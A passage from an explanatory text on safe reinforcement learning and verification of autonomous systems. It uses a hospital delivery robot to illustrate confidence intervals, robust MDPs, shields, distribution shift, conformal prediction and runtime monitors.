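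Finally, a 95% confidence level means that an unsafe robot has at least a 95% chance of being rejected, not that an approved robot has a 95% chance of being safe. Suppose suppliers submit 1,000 robots, of which 900 are just over the limit and 100 are well under it. The test approves about 45 of the unsafe robots and perhaps 80 of the safe ones, so about 36% of the approved robots break the limit. To estimate the chance that a particular approved robot is safe, the hospital also has to know how good the submitted robots usually are.

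## When the model's probabilities are wrong

The linear program sends the delivery robot through the ward on half of its trips because each crossing has an estimated 2% chance of a bump. If the hospital based that estimate on 300 trial crossings with 6 bumps, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%. If the true chance is 4.3%, this policy causes an average of 0.0215 bumps per trip, over twice the limit.

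If the hospital instead plans for the top of the interval, the robot may enter the ward on at most 0.01 / 0.043, or about 23%, of its trips, and the average trip takes about 6.3 minutes, up from 5.5.

| True chance of a bump per crossing | Bumps in 10,000 trips, half-and-half plan | Bumps in 10,000 trips, worst-case plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 35 | 16 |
| 2% | 100 | 47 |
| 4.3% | 215 | 100 |

The worst-case plan takes about 130 extra hours of robot time over those 10,000 trips. It breaks the limit only if the true chance lies above the interval. A trial of this kind produces an interval that falls below the true chance at most 2.5% of the time, because the method splits its 5% error rate equally between the two ends.

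If the true chance is 2%, the robot leaves more than half of its allowance unused. A larger trial would let it use more of the allowance. With 60 bumps in 3,000 crossings, the interval's upper end would be about 2.6% and the robot could use the ward on 39% of its trips, but it would have bumped 60 patients during the trial.

### Planning against a range of probabilities

A robust MDP extends this calculation to tasks with many steps. It has the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary MDP, but a set of possible transition probabilities instead of a single list. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a game in which the agent picks an action, and then an imaginary opponent, called nature, picks from the set the probabilities that are worst for the agent.

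Value iteration solves an ordinary MDP by giving each state a rough value and repeatedly updating it to the best that any action can achieve, given the current values of the next states. Robust value iteration adds nature's choice to each update:

V(s) ← max over a of [ R(s, a) + min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V(s′) ],

where 𝒫(s, a) is the set of probabilities that nature may choose from after action a in state s. If the values measure the risk of harm instead of reward, the agent minimises and nature maximises.

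When each probability has its own interval, nature's best choice is easy to compute. Give every next state its lowest allowed probability, then hand out what remains to the worst states first, up to their upper limits. Suppose the hospital divides the ward's condition into three cases:

| Ward | Chance of a bump | Estimated probability | Interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many patients up | 25% | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.10 |
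| A few patients up | 5% | 0.15 | 0.08 to 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Nobody up | 0% | 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.70 |

The chance of a bump per crossing rises from 2% to 3.5%, so the robot could use the ward on 29% of its trips. The probability of the middle case can only reach 0.20, which is below its upper limit, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and the probability of an empty ward is at least 0.70.

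This method assumes that probabilities can vary independently for each state and action, a property called rectangularity. This assumption can be too pessimistic. If a robot crosses two wards that share the same 20 patients, a crowd in one means fewer people in the other, but the method's worst case can still have crowds in both. The resulting bound is valid but loose. Suilen and colleagues report that without rectangularity, even computing the worst-case value of a fixed decision policy is NP-hard in general.

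### A shield that allows for sampling error

The shield with a safety budget, described earlier, needs the exact probabilities that affect safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement by building the shield on a robust MDP learned from samples.

The method first tries each action in each state many times and computes a Clopper-Pearson interval for every transition. Each interval misses the true probability with a chance of at most τ, so with ψ transitions, all the intervals are correct with probability at least 1 − ψτ. To keep this overall confidence at 95%, τ has to be very small in a large model. In one test environment, a grid with 225 states and five actions, ψ is 225 × 225 × 5, or about 250,000, if nobody knows which transitions are possible, and τ is about 0.0000002. This widens the intervals only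 moderately. For a transition that never occurs in n samples, the upper end is about 16/n, compared with 3.7/n for a single interval at 95%.

Robust value iteration then gives β(s), an upper bound on the chance of breaking the rule from state s if the agent plays as safely as possible and nature plays its worst:

β(s) = min over a of max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) β(s′),

with β = 1 once the agent has broken the rule. The agent starts with a budget p, and the shield works as before, except that the budgets for the next states must average no more than the current one under the worst probabilities in the set.

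If the delivery robot has a budget of 0.01 and the upper end of its interval is 4.3%, the shield lets it enter the ward with probability at most 0.01 / 0.043, or about 23%. This is the same limit as before, but the shield enforces it from the first training trip.

By the soundness theorem, if the true probabilities lie within the learned intervals, every decision policy that the shield permits breaks the rule with probability at most p. The proof applies the earlier budget argument to every choice of probabilities within the intervals. The intervals are all correct with probability at least 1 − ψτ, so the bound holds with at least that confidence. The hospital can therefore report at most a 1% chance of a bump per trip, at 95% confidence. A bump on one trip is little evidence about the next, but a wrong interval is wrong for every trip, so the robot may exceed the 1% limit for as long as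 it runs.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, apart from small errors in computing β, the shield permits every policy that is safe for the whole set, so it blocks no more than the uncertainty requires. As samples accumulate, the intervals shrink and the agent loses less reward to the shield.

A rule can require more than avoiding a bad state. In one grid environment, an agent that hits a bomb must reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for one more. The agent must obey this rule with probability at least 0.99. A small automaton tracks whether the agent still needs to visit the medic. The hospital could write "after a bump, fetch a nurse" in the same way.

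### What happened with few samples

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested a data-streaming task, the grid with bombs, and a Pac-Man-like game, each in two variants. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair and set the overall confidence at 95%. They compared four shields. One used the true probabilities, one treated the observed frequencies as exact, and two were robust, of which only one was given the possible transitions.

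The robust shields met the required safety probability in every environment where the researchers could build them. The shield that used observed frequencies often earned more reward but frequently fell below the required probability at small and moderate sample sizes.

With too few samples, sometimes no robust shield existed. In the version of the game where the agent can slip, the probability intervals were so wide that no policy could meet the requirement under the worst probabilities. Knowing this would be useful to the hospital, since the alternative is a shield that seems to work but may not.

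The experiments are a weak test of the guaranteed probabilities. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and results were averaged over three random seeds. An agent that broke the 99% rule twice as often as allowed would still have a 40% chance of completing all 45 episodes without a violation. Three seeds are also too few to show whether the procedure succeeds 95% of the time. The case for the robust shields therefore rests mainly on the theorem. The experiments give better evidence that the other shield fails, because a few episodes are enough to expose frequent violations.

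All the samples came from a simulator, so the intervals describe the simulator. If the hospital built a simulator from its 300 crossings and set the chance of a bump to 2%, it could draw 20,000 samples and get an interval of about 1.8% to 2.2%. The true chance in the ward could still be 4.3%, so the hospital has to compute the interval from the real crossings.

An engineer who gets no shield will be tempted to collect more data and try again until one appears. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) shows why this breaks the guarantee. A Clopper-Pearson interval is correct 95% of the time at a sample size chosen in advance. If the engineer recomputes it after each sample and stops when it looks good, the chance of an error is higher, because each new interval is another chance to be wrong. If the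 engineer kept recomputing forever, a wrong interval would be certain at some point.

Kueffner and colleagues say that most published methods for checking unknown MDPs by sampling make this mistake, which invalidates their correctness proofs. An engineer can fix it by dividing the 5% error probability among the planned checks. Kueffner and colleagues prefer confidence sequences, which are intervals that are all correct together with 95% probability, however often the engineer checks. Their tool needed about 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best one.

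### Other ways to prepare for a wrong model

Robust constrained reinforcement learning applies the worst-case idea to learners with limits on average cost. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) maximise the worst-case reward while keeping the worst-case cost within the limit.

The usual Lagrangian training replaces the limit with a penalty, and in an ordinary constrained MDP the right penalty gives the same best value. Ma and colleagues show that this can fail in a robust constrained MDP, because the worst-case reward and the worst-case cost may come from different probabilities. (Their example requires a total of 1, but no decision policy can get more than 0.22. With a reachable limit of 1/9, a small gap remains, 1.70 against 1.73.) They therefore drop the penalty. When the worst-case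 cost is too high, their algorithm tries to reduce it, and otherwise it tries to improve the reward and keeps the best acceptable policy found so far.

In one experiment, an ordinary learner and a robust one trained on a grid where every move succeeds, then ran on a slippery version. The ordinary learner took the short path past the hazards, and the robust one took a longer, safer path.

Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, aim to limit the worst moment of a run instead of the total cost. Their formula compares the present cost with the average future cost, so in a random environment it can dilute a rare harm, even though a limit on the worst moment sounds closer to "never". If a bump costs 1, a ward crossing scores 0.02, although a run with a bump has a peak of 1. They say the formula matches the true peak when nothing is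 random.

Intervals for each transition don't suit a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an error bar with each prediction. Before each action, the shield predicts a region for each of the next steps, assuming that the agent takes the action and a backup controller then takes over. It permits the action only if every region is safe and the last one lies inside a zone that the backup controller never leaves.

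The methods differ in what an engineer has to supply:

| Method | Source of the uncertainty set | Further assumptions | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Samples, at a chosen confidence level | A list of possible transitions, or a minimum probability for each | Chance of breaking the rule at most p, during training and afterwards |
| Ma and colleagues | The engineer chooses it | Accurate worst-case estimates, and visits to every state even in the worst case | Worst-case average within the limit at the end of training, up to a tolerance |
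| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | The engineer chooses a radius around the simulator | Training finds the exact optimum of a substitute problem | Worst-case peak score at most ε over the limit |
| Goodall and Belardinelli | A model fitted to the agent's own experience | A backup controller with a safe zone, smooth dynamics, known noise and bounds on disturbances, accurate error bars | Chance of leaving the safe region at most ε, once the error bars are accurate |

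The tolerance in the work of Ma and colleagues grows with the size of the uncertainty set, so the guarantee is weaker when the engineer is less sure of the model. An earlier version of their proof left this term out, and a public review discussion exposed the error. If the set's radius is chosen by hand, nobody can say how likely the set is to contain the real ward, whereas an interval estimated from samples comes with a confidence level.

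Goodall and Belardinelli's shielded agent finished training with no measured safety violations in all ten test environments. Policies trained with CPO, the constrained method with limited updates, stayed safe in 90% to 100% of cases, while those trained with a Lagrangian method were never safe in four environments. But the shielded agent did violate the constraints early in training, before the error bars were accurate. In the hardest environment, a hopping robot earned its full reward for staying upright, but the shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller chose every action. A hospital robot has an obvious backup, which is to slow down or stop, so this approach might suit it better than the hopper.

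### Events that are missing from the model

A proof by model checking needs no interval, because it doesn't use probabilities. The proof about the delivery robot's choices holds whether the corridor is closed on 1% of trips or on 99%. In the rescue robot example, the probability that the second human falls, 0.71875, depends on the assumption that each human moves towards the hole half of the time. The proof that the robot always reaches its target would still hold if the humans did so 90% of the time, because the same moves would be possible.

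The proof is also vulnerable to events that nobody put in the model. Suppose the robot bumps someone in the long corridor on one trip in 1,000. The robot still never enters the ward while it believes the corridor is open, so that proof stands. But the hospital also concluded that nobody gets bumped while the corridor is open, and that conclusion fails about ten times in 10,000 trips.

This omission affects the constrained learner's guarantee less, because the average rises only in proportion to the bumps the model left out, whereas a single bump makes a guarantee of "never" false. Half of the learner's trips now cause an extra 0.001 expected bumps each, which raises the average from 0.01 to 0.0105, only 5% over the limit.

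Adding a possible bump in the corridor to the rule-based agent's model makes the checker return a counterexample to "nobody gets bumped", even if the chance of a bump is one in a million. ETHAN ranks concerns, and the corridor plan now carries two labels, "risk bumping a patient" and "arrive late", while the ward plan carries only the first. The plans tie on the higher-ranked concern and the corridor plan is worse on the lower-ranked one, so the robot always crosses the ward and bumps about 200 patients in 10,000 trips instead of 10. To avoid this, the engineer has to decide which risks are too small to label, which requires the probabilities that the ranking leaves out.

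Robust planning doesn't account for events missing from the model. Suilen and colleagues note that it usually requires every model in the uncertainty set to allow the same transitions, so widening the probability intervals doesn't make a missing event possible.

Data cannot prove that an event is impossible. Kueffner and colleagues use the example of a coin that has only ever landed on tails. If heads has any chance of coming up, then with probability one it eventually will, and otherwise it never will. A finite number of tosses can't distinguish the two cases. A guarantee about everything that will ever happen therefore needs an assumption from outside the data. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) assumes either a complete list of the possible transitions or a minimum probability for every possible transition.

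To rule out unseen outcomes, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add up the lower ends of the intervals for all the outcomes seen so far. If the total exceeds 1 minus the minimum, the remaining probability is too small for another outcome. Ruling out a bump in the corridor at 95% confidence takes about 3,700 trips without one if the minimum is one in 1,000, and 3.7 million if it is one in a million. The data can't justify the minimum itself, and there is no good reason to assume that a bump has either no chance of happening or a chance of at least one in 1,000.

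The hospital can avoid this assumption if its promise covers one trip at a time. After 3,000 corridor trips without a bump, it can add corridor bumps to the model with a probability of at most 0.1%. Planning for both worst cases, 4.3% in the ward and 0.1% in the corridor, lowers the share of trips through the ward from 23% to 21% and raises the average time to about 6.4 minutes. The two bounds hold together with at least 92.5% confidence. But somebody has to think of corridor bumps and make sure the trial records them. If the robot's log counts only bumps in the ward, the 3,000 trips provide no evidence about the risk in the corridor.

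## When conditions change after approval

The hospital's interval for the risk of a ward crossing, 0.7% to 4.3%, accounts for the trial's small size but not for changes in the ward after the trial. If the hospital extends its visiting hours, and during them patients are up and about on 50% of trips instead of 20%, a crossing carries a 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% chance of a bump, which is above the top of the interval. The cautious plan, which sends 23% of trips through the ward, would then cause about 0.0116 bumps per trip and break the limit of 0.01.

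More data from the old conditions would make this worse. The larger trial of 3,000 crossings narrows the interval around the old risk, so the robot could use the ward on 39% of its trips. During visiting hours, that means 0.0195 bumps per trip.

If the hospital knows about the change, it can put it in the model. Suppose a quarter of all trips fall in visiting hours and the robot's state records the time. The linear program then sends no trips through the ward during visiting hours and sends two thirds of the other trips through it. Even with the longer visiting hours, the average is still 0.01 bumps and 5.5 minutes per trip. Changes that nobody put in the model are harder to deal with. Researchers call a difference between the conditions a guarantee assumes and the conditions of use a distribution shift.

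### Trained on one patient, tested on others

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) measures how much of a learner's safety carries over to patients it did not train on. The agents advise simulated people with diabetes on insulin doses and meals, and the patients don't always follow the advice. The researchers trained agents with eight constrained learning algorithms, separately for three age groups and three kinds of diabetes care. They trained each agent on a single patient, then tested it on patients whose bodies respond to insulin differently, a difference the agent could not observe directly. Training episodes lasted one simulated day and tests lasted seven.

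A safe agent was supposed to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for more than 80% of the time. It also had to keep a clinical risk index, which rises when glucose gets dangerously low or high, below 5. These are the results for five of the algorithms:

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
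| CPO | 87% | 77% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88% | 75% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85% | 75% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 83% | 74% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 37% | 39% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients but missed both on the new ones. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. The eighth, PCPO, never learned to control glucose.

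Training on one patient is a severe test, which the researchers chose because data on individual patients is scarce. A developer with a simulator could train on many patients, which would probably shrink the gap. The study is therefore less useful for estimating the loss to expect from a carefully built product than for showing that satisfying a constraint on one patient gives little assurance of satisfying it on others.

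### A shield that forecasts

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield to each trained agent without retraining it. The shield takes the doses the agent is most likely to choose, pairs them with possible meals, and forecasts the patient's glucose for each pair. The forecasting model combines several learned patterns of glucose change and weights them to fit the patient's recent readings. If a forecast drops below 80 mg/dL, the shield makes the agent less likely to choose that action. If glucose is already below 60, the shield ignores the forecasts, blocks insulin and orders sugar.

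Counting the published averages for new patients against the two targets gives this picture:

| Kind of diabetes care | Algorithms meeting both targets, no shield | Algorithms meeting both targets, with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, with insulin pump | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Type 2, with insulin pump | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Type 2, without pump | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The best case was CPO on type 2 patients with a pump, where the shield raised time in range from about 82% to 95%. For patients without a pump, glucose varied more with the shield under three of the algorithms. PCPO's agents stayed below 46% time in range in every group, because the shield can only reweight the actions the agent proposes.

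The shield also comes with a theorem, which assumes that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL. Under that assumption, any action that passes the check at 80 keeps glucose at 70 or above over the forecast period with probability at least 1 − α. But the theorem doesn't establish that α is right for the new patient. The shield also only discourages actions that fail the check, so the agent can still take one. Kwon and colleagues add that an unannounced meal or acute stress may invalidate the forecasts.

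The hospital could copy the idea with a camera at the ward door. A robot that enters only when the ward is empty bumps nobody, whether occupancy is 20% or 50%, but its average trip lengthens from 4.6 to 5.5 minutes. Safety then depends on the camera correctly recognising an empty ward.

### How much change a method allows

An agent that adapts still needs a limit on what it has to adapt to. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) tests simulated robots that have to reach goals or push objects while gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping vary from one episode to the next. The robots aren't told these values, so they estimate the effects of their actions from recent movements.

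Before a risky step, the shield samples several actions, predicts where each one leads, and subtracts a margin for prediction error from the predicted distance to danger. It adjusts this margin as it observes new errors, with a target error rate of 2%. If any actions pass, the shield picks from the best of them. If none pass, it takes the least bad one.

The theorem bounds the long-run share of unsafe steps by

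δ + ε̄(1 − δ),

where δ is the chance that the prediction error exceeds the margin, and ε̄ reflects how often the shield has no safe action to choose. With δ at 2% and ε̄ at zero, the bound is 2%. For a delivery robot that makes one decision per second, this still allows nearly five unsafe seconds in a four-minute trip. If no action passes on a tenth of the steps, the bound rises to almost 12%.

The theorem assumes that the hidden parameters come from the training distribution and that the margin stays accurate. The parameters ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training, and the researchers also tested values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, with extra obstacles. In these tests, the shielded agents balanced reward and safety better than six other methods, which had access to the true parameters. CPO and a method that tracks a safety budget also kept violations low but earned less reward. These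 results are encouraging, but they come from three training runs per method, and the theorem doesn't cover parameters outside the training range.

Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, prove a stronger guarantee under stronger assumptions. Their agent first trains in a simulator, where violations harm nobody, on many tasks drawn from one distribution. It learns a good policy for each representative task and one cautious policy that satisfies the constraint in all of them. On a new task, it starts with the cautious policy and mixes in a more rewarding one. If the observed rewards and costs match the predictions for the more rewarding policy, the agent increases that policy's share. Otherwise it drops the policy and tries another. With high probability, every mixture the agent uses on the new task satisfies the constraint, which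 limits average cost.

The delivery robot's cautious policy would be to always take the corridor. If the ward turned out to be occupied half the time, the robot would start with this policy and then raise its use of the ward towards 20% of trips, the most a 5% risk allows.

The proof assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the practice tasks, and that a single policy satisfies the constraint in every possible task with some margin. A wet floor that made the corridor dangerous would break the second assumption. The proof also treats the new task as fixed. If occupancy jumped from 20% to 50% after the robot had settled on using the ward for half of its trips, the robot would eventually detect the mismatch, but the theorem doesn't cover the trips before that.

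The theorem's requirements are strict even when these assumptions hold. With a discount factor of 0.99, the practice tasks must match the new task to within about 1/159,000 of the safety margin. The researchers' experiment used a grid of 49 squares.

### Reweighting old data for a stated change

If the hospital can say what kind of change to expect, it can sometimes reuse its old trial. Seldonian algorithms return a solution only if it passes a statistical safety test. *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) extends them to cases where some groups become more or less common after deployment but the makeup of each group stays the same. The designer states each group's new share, or a range for it, and the algorithm tests its candidate solution against the worst mix in that range.

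The two groups here are crossings with the ward occupied and crossings with it empty. If the ward was occupied on 60 of the 300 trial crossings, and all 6 bumps happened on those, the chance of a bump in an occupied ward is at most 18.8%, at 95% confidence. If the hospital states that occupancy will not exceed 50%, the risk per crossing is at most 9.4%, and the robot may use the ward on about 11% of its trips without anyone having to run a trial during visiting hours.

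However, the calculation assumes that the chance of a bump in an occupied ward has not changed. If visitors bring small children and that chance rises from 10% to 25%, the robot causes 0.013 bumps per trip and breaks the limit, even though occupancy is still within the stated range.

Conformal prediction handles the same kind of shift for the error margin around a forecast, such as the margin a shield uses. The basic method records the forecast errors in n past cases and sets the margin to the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these errors. If a new case comes from the same conditions, its error falls within the margin with probability at least 1 − α, however accurate the forecasting model is.

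Suppose the robot tells a nurse when it will arrive. Its estimate is always within a minute when the ward is empty, but it is off by more than a minute half the time when the ward is occupied. If the ward is occupied on 20% of trips, a one-minute margin covers 90% of all ward trips. If it is occupied on 50% of trips, the same margin covers only 75%.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this by weighting each past error. The weight w is how much more common that kind of case has become, which is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for occupied wards and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for empty ones. Past case i then counts for

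w(xᵢ) / (Σ w(xⱼ) + w(x)),

where the sum runs over all past cases and x is the new case. The margin is the level that covers 90% of the weighted errors. For the robot, it has to cover 80% of the trips through an occupied ward, so it will be longer than a minute.

They tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, split at random 5,000 times. With a target of 90%, the ordinary margin covered 90.2% of new cases when nothing changed and 82.2% after they shifted the mix of cases. Weighting brought coverage back to 90.8%, but the results varied more from split to split because the margin depends on a few heavily weighted cases. A common formula for the effective number of cases, (Σw)² / Σw², gives 192 for the hospital's 240 empty and 60 occupied crossings, so weighting effectively removes more than a third of its data.

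The 90% is also an average over all the samples the hospital might have collected. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives bounds on the miss rate for a single sample, such as the one the hospital did collect. Even without a shift, the margin from a large sample is too narrow about half of the time. For the hospital's 300 crossings and 90% target, one of the bounds guarantees, at 95% confidence, a miss rate of at most 16% without a shift and 21% with the weights above. To certify 10%, the hospital has to compute a wider margin, using a target above 90%. With more data, that target can be closer to 90%.

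Rare groups reduce the effective sample size less than their weights suggest. In Pournaderi's example, a group grows from 0.05% of the old data to 1% of new cases, so its weight is about 21. For a target of 95%, the effective sample size shrinks about fivefold rather than 21-fold, because the group is still a small part of the new population.

All of these corrections need the old data to include some of every kind of case that will occur later, a condition that *KMM-CP* (2026) states in its version of the weighted theorem. If the robot never crossed the ward during a fire drill, reweighting the old crossings cannot provide evidence about fire drills.

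### Contexts that nobody listed

A rule-based agent's choices don't depend on how often the ward is occupied, but its ethical policy may depend on its situation, or context. ETHAN assumes that all contexts are known, and Dennis and colleagues note that it relies on an outside agent to supply the ranking for each one. A plan can't violate a concern that isn't ranked for the current context. If the hospital robot had ranks for "delivering" but none for "evacuating", it would treat the ward and the corridor as equally good during an evacuation.

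JUNO updates its values as contexts change, and its model checker explores every sequence in which the listed contexts can begin and end. If the hospital lists visiting hours, the check therefore includes runs in which they begin while the robot is halfway down the corridor. In a situation that matches no listed context, JUNO uses its default values. In the smart home, these suit an ordinary day, when people are safe and can see, and under them the utilitarian agent does nothing. If carbon monoxide leaks into the house and nobody has listed that context, the agent still does nothing, even though the proof that it responds to every fire remains true.

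An engineer can make this failure more visible by describing ordinary conditions explicitly and having the agent call a person under any others. This works only if the agent has a sensor that can detect the difference. Without a gas detector, the agent has the same beliefs on a night with a gas leak as on any other night.

### A monitor made from the proof's assumptions

*Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) starts with an assumption that engineers make deliberately to keep a proof small. Its example is a cruise control agent that can receive four facts: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. The model checker would normally try all 16 combinations, but only 12 remain if the engineer assumes that nobody brakes and accelerates at once. If the agent has a bug that makes it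 crash when both pedals are pressed, the proof still succeeds, and the system will crash the first time a driver does this.

In their approach, the engineer writes the assumption once, as a description of the allowed sequences of events in a notation called trace expressions. One program turns the description into the environment for the model checker AJPF, and another turns it into a monitor that runs beside the real agent. The monitor keeps track of which events may come next. It moves to its next state when one of them arrives and reports an error if any other event does.

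During testing, the engineer responds to an error by loosening the assumption and repeating the proof. After deployment, an error can trigger a handover to a person or a failsafe system. In *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021) add a simpler language for writing the assumptions and also apply the method to a simulated Mars rover. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) object more generally to separating assurance during development from assurance in operation, because the resulting argument can't adapt when the system or its surroundings change.

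Because the monitor and the model checker share a description, the checker has already explored any sequence of events that the monitor lets pass without a report. Until the monitor reports something, the agent therefore can't have broken any "never do this" rule that the checker proved. This guarantee doesn't cover "eventually do this" rules, because a run that has gone as expected so far may still stall.

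The delivery robot's proofs assumed that a report on the corridor eventually arrives. No monitor can detect a violation of this assumption, because a missing report could still arrive later. The engineer has to replace "eventually" with a deadline, such as 30 seconds, and then prove again that the robot makes progress under the new assumption.

The monitor also receives only the agent's actions and the beliefs that the sensor software adds or removes in this system. If the corridor sensor wrongly reports a blocked corridor as open, the monitor detects no problem.

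Probabilities are harder to monitor than forbidden events, because one trip can't disprove "occupied 20% of the time". Suppose a door sensor reports on every trip whether the ward is occupied, and an alarm sounds if at least 9 of the 20 reports in a block say "occupied". The alarm sounds falsely in 1% of blocks if occupancy is still 20%, and correctly in 75% of blocks if it has risen to 50%. But a robot that makes 100 trips evenly over 24 hours needs almost five hours to collect 20 reports, and by then the visitors may have gone home. Waiting for injuries would be even slower, because the cautious plan bumps someone only about once in 86 trips during visiting hours.

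### When the alarm sounds

Ferrando and colleagues name three responses to an alarm: handing control to a person, switching to a failsafe, and letting the system reason again about whether it is safe. The available responses depend on where the robot is at the time.

"Stop and call someone" is a plan like any other, and its safety depends on assumptions that can fail. When a hospital delivery robot is at its charging dock, it can wait or take the corridor, and the worst result is probably a late delivery. In a crowded ward, stopping is usually safest, and a nurse can then push the robot out of the way. But during an evacuation, a robot that stops in a doorway blocks the exit. If the robot is carrying adrenaline, every minute it waits for a person to take over may matter more than a bump.

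The engineer should therefore check the fallback without relying on the assumption whose violation set off the alarm. For the cruise control's fallback, the model checker has to consider all 16 combinations of facts, including both pedals being pressed at once. This is feasible if the fallback is much simpler than the main program. Similarly, the diabetes shield orders sugar whenever blood glucose is below 60 mg/dL, so a bad forecast can't prevent treatment.

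Some alarms come too late for any fallback to help. If the cruise control crashes on the same input that breaks the assumption, a monitor running beside it raises the alarm only as the crash happens. To prevent the crash, the monitor would have to sit between the sensors and the agent and check each input before passing it on. Insulin can't be taken back once it is injected, so the diabetes shield is meant to act when danger is predicted, before it occurs.

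The delivery robot has the same difficulty with the locked door at the far end of the corridor. An alarm at the door comes too late, because by then the robot can only get out through the crowded waiting room. The hospital has to put a sensor on the lock for the robot to read before entering the corridor, and stop anyone from locking the door while the robot is inside.

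## Systems that mix verified rules with learned parts

A camera at the ward door would let the delivery robot check that the ward is empty before entering, but the robot would need software that recognises people in pictures. Engineers train such software on examples because nobody can write rules that identify a patient from pixels. The program that chooses the route can still be short enough for a model checker to cover completely.

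Many autonomous systems divide the work between rules and learned parts. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026) explains that rule-based software is often easier to inspect and verify, while learned software usually copes better with large problems. The report grew out of a 2024 workshop, so it collects expert opinion and case studies and is not a systematic review. The value of a proof about the rules depends on whether the learned part supplies the agent's beliefs, proposes its plans or chooses its actions.

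### A detector that supplies the beliefs

Suppose the robot crosses the ward when it believes the ward is empty and otherwise takes the corridor. A model checker proves that it never enters the ward while believing it occupied. Patients are up and about on 20% of trips, and the detector misses them 3% of the time. The robot then enters the ward, and on 10% of those trips it bumps a patient. The rate is 0.2 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.0006 bumps per trip, or 0.6 per 1,000 trips.

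If the detector misses 30% of occupied wards at night, the robot causes 6 bumps in 1,000 night trips. The proof holds both by day and at night, because the robot enters an occupied ward only when its detector has reported the ward empty.

The proof still does useful work. Without it, the robot might also enter wards in which the detector had noticed a patient. With it, the hospital only has to consider the misses:

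P(bump) ≤ P(occupied) × P(missed, if occupied) × P(bump, if occupied and missed).

The hospital can bound each factor separately without understanding how the detector works. Suppose the detector misses 18 of 600 test pictures of an occupied ward, or 3%. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the miss rate is then 4.4% at 95% confidence. The earlier trial gave a bound of 18.8% on the chance of a bump in an occupied ward, and the hospital has stated that occupancy will not exceed 50%. The product is 0.5 × 0.044 × 0.188, or about 0.004 bumps per trip. This is under the limit of 0.01 with at least 90% confidence, since each of the two measured bounds has at most a 5% chance of being wrong.

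The formula assumes that the ward doesn't change after the picture is taken. If a patient gets out of bed after the robot has entered, the patient may get hurt even though the detector missed nothing.

### When the measured miss rate does not apply

A 3% miss rate is an average over the test pictures. If one test picture in ten was taken at night, a detector that misses no occupied wards by day but 30% of them at night has a 3% miss rate overall. A hospital that runs the robot only at night would then get ten times as many bumps as it expected, so it should test the detector on day and night pictures separately.

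The chance of a bump may also be higher when the detector has missed someone. The 18.8% comes from crossings on which the robot could steer around people. If it steers by the same camera, it won't steer around a patient the detector missed. In the worst case, it bumps somebody on every crossing where the detector misses someone, and the bound rises from 0.004 to 0.022 bumps per trip, more than twice the limit. A laser scanner that stops the robot without using the camera would make these bumps less likely.

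Errors can also cluster from one picture to the next. The table compares three rules for entering the ward, assuming that the robot misses 3% of the time per picture and that the ward stays occupied while it is looking.

| Rule for entering | Bumps per 1,000 trips if each picture has a separate 3% chance of a miss | Bumps per 1,000 trips if the detector always misses the same patients |
|---|---|---|
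| One picture shows an empty ward | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Three pictures in a row show an empty ward | 0.0005 | 0.6 |
| Look up to 20 times, and enter as soon as a picture shows an empty ward | 9.1 | 0.6 |

The three-picture rule would make the robot over 1,000 times safer if the detector's errors were independent from one picture to the next. But if the detector can't recognise a patient in a dark dressing gown, two more pictures of the same patient don't help.

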